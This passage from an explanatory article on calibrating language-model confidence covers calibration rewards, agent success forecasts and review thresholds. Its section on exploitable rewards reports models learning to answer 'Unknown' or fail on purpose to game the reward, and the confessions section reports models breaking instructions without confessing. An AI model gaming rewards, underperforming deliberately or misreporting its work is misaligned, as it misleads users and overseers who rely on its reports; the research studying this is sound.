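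$$\int_0^q 1\,dt + \int_q^1 (2t-1)\,dt = 1 - (1-q)^2$$

and a wrong one earns $-q^2$. These are exactly the RLCR rewards. A model trained with RLCR is in effect preparing for a user whose threshold it doesn't know.

### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often lacked the facts it needed. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six other question sets covering trivia, maths, science and common sense.

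| | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

After reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model's calibration error equalled its error rate and its AUROC was 0.5, the same results as a model that always states 100% confidence. Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR) nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point.

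The gain in telling right answers from wrong ones was smaller. RLCR's Brier score on HotpotQA was 0.21, while stating 62% confidence for every answer would have scored 0.235. Much of the improvement therefore came from getting the average confidence right. On the other datasets, training cut the calibration error by about half, but the remaining average gap of 21 points between confidence and accuracy is too large to justify showing users the confidence as a percentage.

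Training on 15,000 maths problems gave a similar result. RLCR matched RLVR's accuracy on maths (about 73%) and cut the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10, but its error on other subjects was 0.25. A version first trained on 500 written examples of uncertainty analysis was better calibrated, with errors of 0.08 on maths and 0.18 on other subjects, but its accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for plain RLCR.

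RLCR also has the model write an analysis of its uncertainty before it states a number. Asking the RLVR model for the same analysis barely helped, lowering its error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34. Without the analysis, the RLCR model used fewer than half as many tokens and reached an error of 0.09, so most of the benefit came from the reward.

In a follow-up, *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained models to list several answers, each with its own confidence. A reply about the bridge might give 60% to 1931, 30% to 1928 and 10% to 1934, which is more useful than "1931, 60%" to someone with access to an archive. But in medical diagnosis, the first condition listed was correct only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for a model trained by RLCR to give one answer.

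### Rewards that a model can exploit

Small changes to the reward can bring back the incentive to fail on purpose. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which rewards are safe. Let $f(q)$ be the reward for a right answer with confidence $q$, and $g(q)$ the reward for a wrong one. If both functions are smooth, the reward gives no incentive for deliberate errors or dishonest confidence under three conditions:

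1. At every $q$, $q\,f'(q) = -(1-q)\,g'(q)$. When the true chance of success is $q$, a small change in stated confidence then gains as much from right answers as it loses from wrong ones.
2. As confidence rises, $f$ never falls and $g$ never rises.
3. At a confidence close to 0, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

The last condition removes the incentive to make deliberate errors. If the model reports its confidence honestly, its average reward on a question it has a chance $p$ of answering correctly is $p f(p) + (1-p)g(p)$. Given the first condition, the slope of this function is $f(p) - g(p)$. The second condition prevents this difference from shrinking as $p$ rises, so if it starts at zero or above, a better chance of being right never lowers the average reward.

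RLCR only just passes, because right and wrong answers both earn 0 at a confidence of 0. If a developer doubles the squared penalty to put more weight on calibration, a right answer at zero confidence earns −1 and a wrong one still earns 0. Honest effort then earns $p(2p-1)$ on average, which is negative whenever $p$ is below one half. A logarithmic penalty is riskier still, because honest effort earns less on average than a wrong answer at zero confidence on any question with less than about a 65% chance of success.

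Tan, Lin and colleagues then trained models with these rewards to see whether the models would exploit them in practice. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5 3B on a version of HotpotQA with some source paragraphs removed.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness with doubled squared penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
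| Correctness with logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Squared penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the doubled penalty, accuracy fell by more than half on hard questions and by about a sixth on easy ones. This would be expected if the model gave up more often on hard questions. Some models learned to answer "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

An honest "Unknown" isn't always bad for users, and Kalai and colleagues want models to say it more often. The problem here is that nobody chose the threshold for saying it. On DeepMath, a set of difficult maths problems, the same doubled penalty cut accuracy from 39–53% to almost zero at every level of difficulty. On another maths set, BigMath, it did almost no damage, even on problems that the model solved only a third of the time. The theory predicts when giving up would earn a higher reward, but not whether a model will learn to give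 up during training.

A safe reward doesn't guarantee good training either. A model trained with one that satisfies all the conditions reached 33% accuracy on easy DeepMath problems, compared with 53% for a model rewarded for correctness alone. Tan, Lin and colleagues also designed safe rewards that penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence, or the reverse, and the trained models mostly leaned in the intended direction. Penalizing overconfidence more could be useful in a product where false reassurance does more harm than needless doubt.

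### Models that never practise low confidence

Training can also fail because the model sees too few examples of justified doubt. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) preregistered an experiment to teach Gemma 3 4B to state how reliably it could answer a question. The model answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each. Cacioli gave each question a target confidence based on how many of the ten answers were correct, from 5% for none to 95% for all, then fine-tuned the model to state that target after its answer.

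The plan kept only questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid teaching the model false answers. It failed, and on new questions AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. The filter had removed nearly all the questions with low confidence targets, so the model could do well in training by stating 95% confidence every time.

Cacioli then repeated the training with all 2,000 questions, which was not part of the registered plan. AUROC rose to 0.774, while a control model trained on shuffled targets stayed at 0.501. But accuracy again fell, to 49.7%, and the model almost always stated its confidence as either 95% or 5%. Answers at 95% were right 77% of the time, and answers at 5% were right 22%. Recalibration would correct those two values for similar questions. A developer with access to the activations might skip the training, since a probe on the original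 model had reached an AUROC of 0.837 without changing its answers.

The paper describes this as compressing ten-answer consistency, which has an AUROC of 0.999, into one reply. That comparison is misleading because the ten-answer score measures how many answers are correct, which requires an answer key, rather than how many agree.

Reinforcement learning has a similar weakness. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three reasoning models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses to maths problems. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model using what the model itself produces, so it learns little about confidence values that rarely come up. In a simplified version, where the model picks from a fixed list of values, the training signal for value $i$ is

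$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

Here $\eta_i$ is the model's internal score for that value, $\pi_i$ is the probability of stating it, $u_i$ is the average reward for stating it, and $J$ is the average reward over all values. The difference $u_i - J$ is at most 1, so if the model states 20% once in a thousand responses, the signal for 20% can't exceed 0.001, even when 20% is exactly right.

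After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B still tended to state one of a few high confidence scores. On a harder maths test, its accuracy was 39% lower than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 10% lower.

Their proposed remedy, CalibSFT, adds a round of fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and each answer gets a confidence target halfway between the question's success rate and the answer's own outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 30 of the 50 answers are right, right answers get a target of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.3. The average target is still 0.6, but the model also learns to separate good answers from bad ones. The researchers balance the data so that every target value appears equally often. The model learns only which confidence to state from wrong answers, not their reasoning, which may avoid the problem that Cacioli's filter was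 meant to solve.

The table shows averages over eight sets of maths problems and eight sets of other questions.

| Qwen3-8B | Calibration error, maths | AUROC, maths | Calibration error, other | AUROC, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| RLVR | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| RLCR | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.71 |

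These results support RLCR more than the paper's title suggests. Wang and colleagues write that AUROC didn't rise during RLCR training, yet on their own benchmarks it was clearly higher after training than before. The bunching of confidence values seems to limit the reward's effect without eliminating it. Accuracy held up with CalibSFT too, but the calibration error on other subjects was still 18 points, close to what Damani and colleagues found with an older model.

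### Confessions, and models in public use

OpenAI has tried rewarding honesty separately from the answer. After replying, the model writes a confession about whether it followed its instructions. According to OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest*, training rewards the confession only for honesty, and admitting a fault never lowers the reward. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that the quality of an ordinary answer depends on correctness, completeness, honesty, style and more. A separate confession lets developers reward honesty without weighing it against the other qualities.

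In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. That figure appears to be a share of all cases, including those where the model followed its instructions. If the model misbehaved in a fifth of all cases, it would have failed to confess in about 22% of the cases where it misbehaved.

Confession training is also no substitute for a tested estimate of factual correctness, because confessing to a broken instruction is a different task from recognising a factual error. A model that cheated on a test has a record of the cheating in its own text, but a model that learned the wrong year for the bridge has no record of the error and would honestly report no fault.

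Researchers tried the calibration rewards described here on open models with at most 8 billion parameters, and OpenAI presents its confession model as a proof of concept. The available figures for models in public use are mostly about abstention. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% of the questions in a factual test, compared with 1% for the older o4-mini. A change that large suggests different training, but we can't tell from an abstention rate which reward was used. Developers who rent a model can't choose its training reward, but they can check its stated confidence on their own questions and fit a correction.

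## Confidence in long answers and multi-step tasks

Suppose the chatbot writes a two-page history of the grandmother's village, with 20 separate claims that each have a 95% chance of being right. If errors in different claims are independent, the chance that the whole history is free of error is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

A label of "95%" would be accurate for a typical claim and "36%" for the history as a whole, but neither number would help her find a mistake.

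Errors in real text are rarely independent. Suppose there is a 4% chance that the chatbot has confused the village with another of the same name, which makes all 20 claims wrong. For each claim to be right 95% of the time overall, it must be right about 99% of the time when the chatbot has the right village. The chance of an error-free history is then 0.96 × 0.9896²⁰, or 78%. It would be 95% if the claims were always all right or all wrong, and zero if every history contained exactly one wrong claim. All three cases average one error per history, so a developer who wants to know how often whole answers are error-free has to measure whole answers.

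### Scoring an answer claim by claim

Estimating each claim separately at least tells the reader where to look. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, compared several ways of doing this with five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. The models wrote 500 biographies and answered 400 requests for facts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. One of the simplest methods did as well as more complex ones, or nearly so:

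1. A language model splits the answer into short claims, about 25 per answer.
2. The model that wrote the answer responds to the same request ten more times.
3. A smaller model estimates the probability that each new response implies the claim. The average of the ten probabilities is the claim's confidence.

This method had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.79 on the biographies and 0.67 to 0.72 on the other topics. Five extra responses worked about as well as ten. Few methods had a calibration error below 0.1, so the scores are more useful for ranking claims than as percentages to display.

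For Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, removing the least confident half of the claims raised the share of correct ones from 72% to about 90%. Out of every 100 claims, this removes about 23 wrong ones and 27 right ones. If the developer marked those 50 claims instead of deleting them, 46% of the marks would be on real errors, and 82% of the errors would be marked. These marks would be far better than the translation error marks described earlier, although errors are also much more common here. Even after the deletions, a biography with 12 remaining claims would have only a 28% chance of being free of errors, assuming errors were independent.

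Bouchard and colleagues also combined the claim scores into one score for the whole answer. The average predicted the share of correct claims better than the lowest score did, which is unsurprising because that share is itself an average. This result doesn't show that averaging is better for a reader who needs every claim to be right.

### Errors from splitting the text

Splitting an answer into claims can introduce errors. For medical answers, *MedScore* (2025) lists invented claims, claims that can't be understood on their own, omissions, duplicates and claims that lose a condition. Duplicates make an average count the same fact twice. Losing a condition can be dangerous, as when "take two tablets if you have a fever" becomes "take two tablets".

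*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) proposes that context missing from a claim matters only if restoring it would change the verdict from true to false, or the reverse. Suppose a bridge opened to pedestrians in 1931 and to cars in 1934. The claim "The bridge opened in 1934" is false, but adding "to cars" makes it true.

*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that when an answer is split too little, a checker may accept a claim even though the evidence supports only some of its parts. But very small claims can be hard to test. Farquhar and colleagues extended semantic entropy to long answers by turning each claim into a question and checking whether the model answered it consistently. Bouchard and colleagues found that this worked poorly with very short claims, such as "Katherine Ryan was an actor". If the question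 is "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?", the model can correctly answer "comedian" or "writer", and the disagreement makes a true claim look doubtful.

### Replacing doubtful details with vaguer ones

Deleting a doubtful claim also removes any correct information it contains. In the earlier example, the chatbot's ten answers about the bridge were 1931, 1928 or 1934. Instead of deleting the date, the chatbot could say that the bridge opened between 1928 and 1934, which is still informative and agrees with all ten answers.

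*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) automated this approach. The model gives a confidence level for each claim and writes a series of vaguer versions of the doubtful ones. The software picks the most specific version that passes a confidence threshold, and the model then rewrites the text from the selected claims.

To compare this with deletion, they needed a measure of how much information remains. If $N$ is the number of people in a database and $n$ is the number who fit a claim about a person, the claim's information is

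$$I = 1 - \frac{\ln n}{\ln N}$$

Of about 12.4 million people in Wikidata, a public database, 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28. The researchers plotted the error rate against the share of information kept for five models. A smaller area under this curve means a better method. Making claims less specific, rather than deleting them, reduced the area by 21% for biographies and 13% for questions on other subjects.

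The method can't help with a wrong claim that the model states with high confidence, and rewriting the text can drop or alter claims. A reader also can't tell whether a vague date reflects doubt or just the writer's style. Goren and colleagues recommend telling users when the software has made a claim less specific, at least where mistakes have serious consequences. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) instead trains a model to reason in separate claims, each with its own confidence.

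### Before, during and after an agent's work

An agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps with tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code. Multiplying the success rates of its steps would be misleading, because an agent can break a program at one step, see a test fail at the next and then repair the damage. There are also often several good routes to the same result, so "the right step" has no clear meaning. Researchers therefore usually ask for the probability that the whole task will succeed. Its use depends on when the agent gives it:

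- A forecast before the work helps the user decide whether to delegate the task.
- A running estimate during the work can trigger an early stop or a request for help.
- A report of success afterwards influences whether the user accepts the result.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested all three on 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where a task requires changes to about four files on average. Another copy of the same model made the estimates and could not run the code at any stage. It had access to the task and existing code for the forecast, the agent's progress so far during the work, and the finished change afterwards. The table gives the average estimates.

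| | Actual success | Before | 25% done | 50% done | 75% done | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

Late in the work, Claude's average confidence fell below its actual success rate. Its confidence fell about as much on tasks it went on to solve as on those it failed, and so barely distinguished the two (AUROC 0.52). Once the judge saw a finished change, the average rose to 61%.

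Seeing the solution didn't help the models tell success from failure. The AUROC was 0.53 to 0.64 for their forecasts and 0.51 to 0.58 for their estimates afterwards, although with only 100 tasks the differences are within the margin of error. The later estimates had Brier scores of 0.36 to 0.65. Always stating each model's actual success rate would have scored better, at 0.17 to 0.23.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) had ten model set-ups estimate their chance of success after every tool call on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark. All were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more confident as they worked, whereas confidence fell in the study by Kaddour and colleagues. The two studies used different models and tasks, and Kaddour and colleagues prompted the judge to look for signs of confusion, which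 may have lowered its confidence. Only four of the ten set-ups separated successes from failures significantly better after submission than at the first step.

### Whether agents learn from failure

Barkan and colleagues also offered models nine contracts in a row, with reasoning switched off. A model that accepted a contract earned $1 if it solved a coding task and lost $1 if it failed. Each model could solve about half of its tasks, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. After a few contracts, Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted only about half of those offered, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and earned about nothing.

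Sonnet's AUROC didn't improve. But declining contracts at random would also have earned nothing, so its estimates must already have contained some information about which tasks it would fail. Experience made it act more cautiously on that information. Even when they could see their own past failures, all the models still predicted success more than half the time.

*The Little Scientist* (2026) found that agents designing and testing algorithms did not get better with experience at predicting how well the algorithms would score. Before each test, the agent predicted a range for the algorithm's score. Across five versions of the agent, the actual score fell within that range only 32% to 61% of the time, and when it fell outside, it was usually too low.

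### Training agents and reading their activations

Developers can also train an agent's confidence against the outcome of the whole task. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) did this with a small Qwen model playing ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. The calibration error over all steps fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the reward. Much of the improvement came from the model learning that success was rare. Only about 6% of steps belonged to successful attempts, and average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%.

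The ranking also improved, with AUROC in the first three steps of each attempt rising from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. But the agent had mainly learned to recognise tasks that it would fail. It was no better at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, which is what a user needs when deciding whether to stop an attempt and start again. In another text game, TextWorld, this ability did improve in the early steps. Over all steps, how long the attempt had lasted predicted failure at least as well as the trained confidence.

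Activations can be more informative than token probabilities for checking work after it is done. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) trained probes on the activations of three small coding models at the points where the models chose an action, in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* The table shows the results for the largest model, Qwen2.5-Coder 14B.

| | Success rate | AUROC, token probability | AUROC, probe |
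|---|---|---|---|
| Bash commands | 33.5% | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Database queries | 71.3% | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Python functions | 51.0% | 0.56 | 0.71 |

The probe averages activations over the whole attempt, so these figures don't show how well it would work as an early warning. The tasks were also short, with at most ten turns.

*Agent psychometrics* (2026) predicts whether an agent will succeed without using the agent's own forecast. It bases the prediction on which model the agent uses, the software around the model and features of the task. Some of those features come from the task's tests and known solution, which a user with a new request won't have.

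### How tools change confidence

Tools can give a model evidence it lacks. A compiler rejects invalid code, a test exposes wrong output, and a search may turn up a newspaper report on the bridge's opening. Yona and colleagues argue that agents still need a good sense of their own uncertainty, because they must decide when to search and how much to trust the results.

In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model without tools, the same model with tools but no extra training, and versions trained to use search or run code. The confidence figures in the table cover only questions that the model got wrong in all three settings.

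| | Accuracy, no tool | Accuracy, trained with tool | Confidence when wrong, no tool | Confidence when wrong, trained with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, search | 15.5% | 43.1% | 88% | 95% |
| HotpotQA, search | 18.7% | 27.4% | 86% | 97% |
| MATH-500, code | 63.4% | 77.0% | 97% | 89% |
| AIME 2024, code | 12.2% | 18.2% | 97% | 87% |

Search produced many more right answers, but it also made the model more confident in answers that stayed wrong. Xuan and colleagues suggest that this is because a search nearly always returns something, and the model treats finding text as a sign that its answer is right. Code, by contrast, can fail with an error message. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment also used different subjects and training methods for the two tools, which could also explain the difference. Confidence of 87% is still very high for wrong answers.

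Xuan and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that search makes overconfidence worse. On Natural Questions, the trained search agent's average confidence was about 53 percentage points above its accuracy. Without search the gap was probably over 70 points, since the model was right only 15.5% of the time and stated about 88% confidence even when wrong. On HotpotQA the gap seems to have changed little. A developer should therefore check both the overall gap and the model's confidence in the answers it still gets wrong.

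They also trained search agents with confidence rewards. With RLCR, the small model's calibration error on Natural Questions was 0.09 instead of 0.53, but its accuracy was only 22%, which suggests it had learned to give up on hard questions. To prevent this, their own reward gives every right answer at least 1 point and every wrong answer at most 0. Accuracy stayed at 45.5%, but calibration error was 0.30.

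### Claims of completion and independent checks

When an agent reports that it has finished, the user needs to know how often such reports are wrong. In the SWE-bench Pro experiment, the judge gave 72% of the failed changes at least a 70% chance of success after an ordinary review, so a user who accepted every change rated that highly would have accepted most of the failures.

Kaddour and colleagues then told the judge to look for bugs before giving an estimate, which reduced the 72% to 45%. In one case, the judge's ordinary review gave an 85% chance of success to a change that added a field to a book search. When told to look for bugs, the judge found that another part of the program would leave the field out of the results, and it gave the change a 25% chance. The change did fail.

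For GPT-5.2 Codex, however, the new prompt lowered confidence equally for good and bad changes, so recalibration would have had the same effect at a lower cost. For Gemini and Claude, the prompt lowered confidence more for bad changes, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The average estimates were still 20 to 40 points too high, and the longer review cost 52 cents per task instead of 23.

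An agent that can run tests has better evidence than a judge that only reads code. But if the agent wrote the tests itself, they may repeat any misunderstanding it has of the request. If the agent reports the tests and their results, the user can check them and add a test that the agent hasn't seen.

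## Deciding what to release, withhold or send for review

A developer with a quality estimate for an output can release the output, pay someone to review it, or withhold it. The right choice depends on the estimate, how much harm an error would do, and how much a review costs.

### A threshold from costs

Let $E$ be the cost of an error that reaches the user and $R$ the cost of a review. If an output has a probability $p$ of being right, releasing it costs $(1-p)E$ on average. Reviewing it costs $R$, provided the reviewer corrects every error. Releasing is therefore cheaper when

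$$(1-p)E < R, \quad\text{or}\quad p > 1 - \frac{R}{E}$$

If an error costs $50 and a review costs $2, the confidence threshold for releasing an answer without review is 1 − 2/50 = 96%. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* proves that no other rule based on confidence alone has a lower expected cost if the confidence is calibrated.

If outputs with a stated confidence of 96% are right only 85% of the time, releasing each one costs an average of 0.15 × 50 = 7.50 dollars. Releasing 1,000 of them costs about 7,500 dollars, while reviewing them would have cost 2,000. Underconfidence also wastes money, though less. Releasing an output that is right 98% of the time costs an average of 1 dollar, but if its stated confidence is 90%, the developer pays 2 dollars to review it.

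*Confidence Is Not a Promise* measured this kind of loss with Laya, an open model that picks what a voice-assistant user wants from a list of options. When an error was counted as ten times as bad as a review, applying the formula to Laya's raw confidence led to an average loss equivalent to 0.99 reviews per request. Temperature scaling reduced this to 0.79. When an error was counted as 100 times as bad, the loss was 3.04 with raw confidence and 1.28 after scaling. Reviewing every request would have given a loss of exactly 1, so in the second case the developer would have done better to ignore the confidence scores, even after scaling. A single temperature can leave the highest scores miscalibrated, and those are the ones that matter when errors are far worse than reviews.

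Reviewers also miss errors. If they miss a share $m$ of them, the threshold becomes

$$p > 1 - \frac{R}{(1-m)E}$$

With the same costs, the confidence threshold for releasing output without review falls from 96% to 95% if reviewers miss a fifth of the errors, and to 92% if they miss half, because a review is then worth less. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) likewise counts the loss that remains after review, including loss from cases that the reviewer can't resolve.

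The English speaker with the Spanish leaflet may have nobody to review it, so her alternative is not to send it. If a correct translation is worth $V$ to her neighbour and a wrong one does harm $E$, sending it is better on average when $pV > (1-p)E$, which means

$$p > \frac{E}{E+V}$$

If the harm is five times the benefit, she needs a confidence above 83%.

### A thousand translated segments

Suppose a system translates 1,000 segments, and 700 are error-free by the WMT26 definition. An estimator passes 500 of them.

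| | Free of error | Faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 450 | 50 |
| Held back | 250 | 250 |

The "error-free" label has a precision of 450/500 = 90% and a recall of 450/700 = 64%. The Matthews correlation coefficient is 0.44. If the company publishes every segment labelled "error-free" and reviews the rest, it will publish 50 faulty segments and review 250 good ones unnecessarily.

Whether this is good enough depends on the cost of an error. The table assumes that each review costs $2 and that reviewers correct every error in the outputs they check.

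| Cost of one error | Release all | Review only what the estimator holds back | Review all |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | $900 | $1,150 | $2,000 |
| $10 | $3,000 | $1,500 | $2,000 |
| $50 | $15,000 | $3,500 | $2,000 |

The estimator saves money only if an error costs between 2 and 10 times as much as a review. Below that range, even the held-back segments aren't worth reviewing, though half of them are faulty. Above it, the passed segments are worth reviewing too, because 10% of them are faulty.

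The filter is probably adequate for hotel reviews, since readers can usually tolerate a garbled sentence. It is also reasonable to use it to select training data for another model, because it raises the share of error-free segments from 70% to 90% and nobody depends on any single segment. For health guidance, a bilingual person should read the whole text, because a leaflet made of ten segments that passed the filter would have only a 35% chance of being error-free if errors were independent. Averages also count all errors equally, although one reversed instruction may do more harm than 50 clumsy phrases.

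### Spending a fixed review budget

Many organisations know how much they can review but not what an error costs. Garland and Berger (2026), in *ROC Analysis for Evaluating Translation Quality Estimation Systems*, describe how to set a threshold in that case. Both work at translation firms. Their method starts with a sample of translations that people have already labelled as faulty or error-free:

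1. Sort the sample from the worst estimated quality to the best.
2. If the organisation can review 20% of its text, take the score that separates the worst 20% from the rest as the threshold.
3. Count the faulty segments on the better side of it. Their share of the whole sample estimates how many errors will remain after review.

An organisation can also start from the number of errors it will tolerate. If it can accept two faulty segments per 100, it moves the threshold until only that many remain, then checks how much it has to review.

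The sample needs to match the real work in language pair, subject, type of text, and the person or system that translated it. Garland and Berger suggest at least about 50 faulty and 50 error-free segments. If only 1% of segments are faulty, finding 50 of them means labelling around 5,000. A sample from an older translation system can make a quality estimator look more accurate than it will be on a newer system's output. In their tests on English-to-German translation, a version of GEMBA had an AUROC of 0.83 on the output of a weak system but 0.69 on GPT-4's, probably because better systems make subtler errors.

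What the score measures matters as well. Phrase, a company that sells translation software, trained research versions of its quality estimator partly on corrected translations in 226 language pairs, as Hrabal, Glembek and colleagues (2025), in *CUNI and Phrase at WMT25 MT Evaluation Task*, explain. One of the scores that these versions learned to predict is

$$\text{score} = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\text{penalty points}}{\text{words in the source}}\right)$$

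With the usual MQM penalties, a 20-word segment with one major error scores 1 − 5/20 = 0.75, while a 100-word segment with the same error scores 0.95. If a customer reviewed only segments scoring below 0.90, the long segment would be released with its major error even if the estimator predicted both scores perfectly. A customer who wants to catch every major error needs either a separate warning for major errors or a threshold that depends on segment length.

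### Finding the worst translations from Pali

Metzger (2026), in *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, tested review budgets on translations from Pali, the language of an early Buddhist canon. Few people can translate Pali. Three models, from DeepSeek, Qwen and Grok, translated 15,493 passages into English. For a sample of 3,000 translations, three stronger models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6) used a published human translation to judge which contained major errors. Metzger then compared ways of ranking the translations without the human translation.

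The best ranking came from averaging the three stronger models' scores on a scale from 0 to 100. A panel of models that were closer in ability to the translators and never scored their own work did worse.

| Share reviewed | Major errors found, stronger judges | Major errors found, peer judges | Reviewed translations with a major error, stronger judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59% | 44% | 82% |
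| 10% | 82% | 61% | 56% |
| 20% | 95% | 79% | 33% |

If reviewers had checked 10% of the translations, 38 of the 207 major errors would have remained in the other 2,700, or in about 1.4% of those unreviewed translations. Metzger deliberately included extra high-risk translations in the sample, so these percentages don't apply directly to the whole collection, where an estimated 2.9% of translations had major errors.

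The stronger judges had a further advantage because the same three models had also supplied the labels. To check for this, Metzger, who has formal training in Pali, labelled 500 translations by hand. On these labels, the stronger judges' AUROC for major errors fell from 0.970 to 0.924, and the peer judges' from 0.885 to 0.789, so shared labels don't fully explain the gap between the panels. The share of errors found with a 10% review budget fell from 82% to 47%, mostly because the hand-labelled set contained 91 major errors and 50 reviews can find at most 55% of them.

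Signals that take less computation could help decide which passages to send to the strong judges. Metzger gave each Pali passage a novelty score, which was higher for rare words and lower for the canon's stock phrases. The score is available before translation begins, and reviewing the 20% of translations with the most novel sources would have found an estimated 49% of the major errors in the whole collection. But adding novelty to the stronger judges' scores made the ranking worse. Hard passages are more likely to be mistranslated, but novelty can't show whether a particular translation contains errors.

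### Thresholds with a guarantee

A developer might label 1,000 outputs, find the lowest confidence threshold at which 95% of the accepted ones are right, and promise users 95% accuracy. That promise would fail in about half of such cases, because the sample's accuracy can be above or below the true value and the lowest passing threshold leaves no margin for sampling error.

Conformal methods and their relatives add that margin. One of them, Learn then Test, works like this:

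1. Choose a target accuracy $\alpha$, such as 95%, and an acceptable risk $\delta$ of missing it, such as 5%.
2. Collect labelled outputs that resemble those the system will handle.
3. Start from a high threshold. Count the $n$ outputs above it and the $c$ of them that are right.
4. Calculate how likely it would be to get at least $c$ right if the true accuracy were only $\alpha$. If this probability is at most $\delta$, the threshold passes.
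5. Lower the threshold and repeat until one fails, then use the last one that passed.

The test in the fourth step is

$$P\bigl(\text{Bin}(n,\alpha) \ge c\bigr) \le \delta$$

where $\text{Bin}(n,\alpha)$ is the number of right answers among $n$ when each has a probability $\alpha$ of being right. If every accepted output is right, the left side is $\alpha^n$, so a target of 95% needs at least 59 accepted outputs and a target of 99% needs 299. In the translation example, 450 correct segments out of 500 would pass a target of 87% but not one of 90%. The method uses only the order of the scores, so they don't have to be calibrated.

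*Confidence Is Not a Promise* compared the simple rule with Learn then Test in 190 tests, drawing thousands of labelled samples in each. The simple rule missed its target in clearly more than 5% of the samples in 147 tests, while Learn then Test did so in none. However, the guarantee can greatly reduce coverage, as it did for Jev, a commercial decision model, on Portuguese requests.

| Target accuracy | Handled automatically, simple rule | Samples that missed the target | Handled automatically, Learn then Test | Samples that missed the target |
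|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99% | 42% | 97% | 3% |
| 99% | 85% | 39% | 34% | 1% |

Jev rounds its probabilities to two decimals and gives 1.00 to nearly three quarters of its answers. In many samples no threshold could be certified at 99%, so Jev handled nothing by itself.

*Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) points out that ordinary conformal thresholds generally don't limit the error rate among released outputs. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026), a conformal method for translating English into formal logic, limits released errors as a share of all outputs, including those withheld. By that measure, the translation example has an error rate of 5%, although 10% of the released translations are faulty. Developers should check which of the two rates a guarantee covers before relying on it.

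### Ranges for translation scores

Conformal methods can also put a range around a quality score. Zerva and Martins (2023), in *Conformalizing Machine Translation Evaluation*, did this for a version of COMET that compares translations with a human reference. For each labelled translation, they divided the gap between the human score $y$ and the predicted score $\hat{y}$ by the estimator's own measure of uncertainty, $u$:

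$$s = \frac{|y-\hat{y}|}{u}$$

With 1,000 labelled translations and a target of covering 90% of human scores, the method sets $q$ to the 901st smallest value of $s$. The range for a new translation is $\hat{y} \pm q\,u$.

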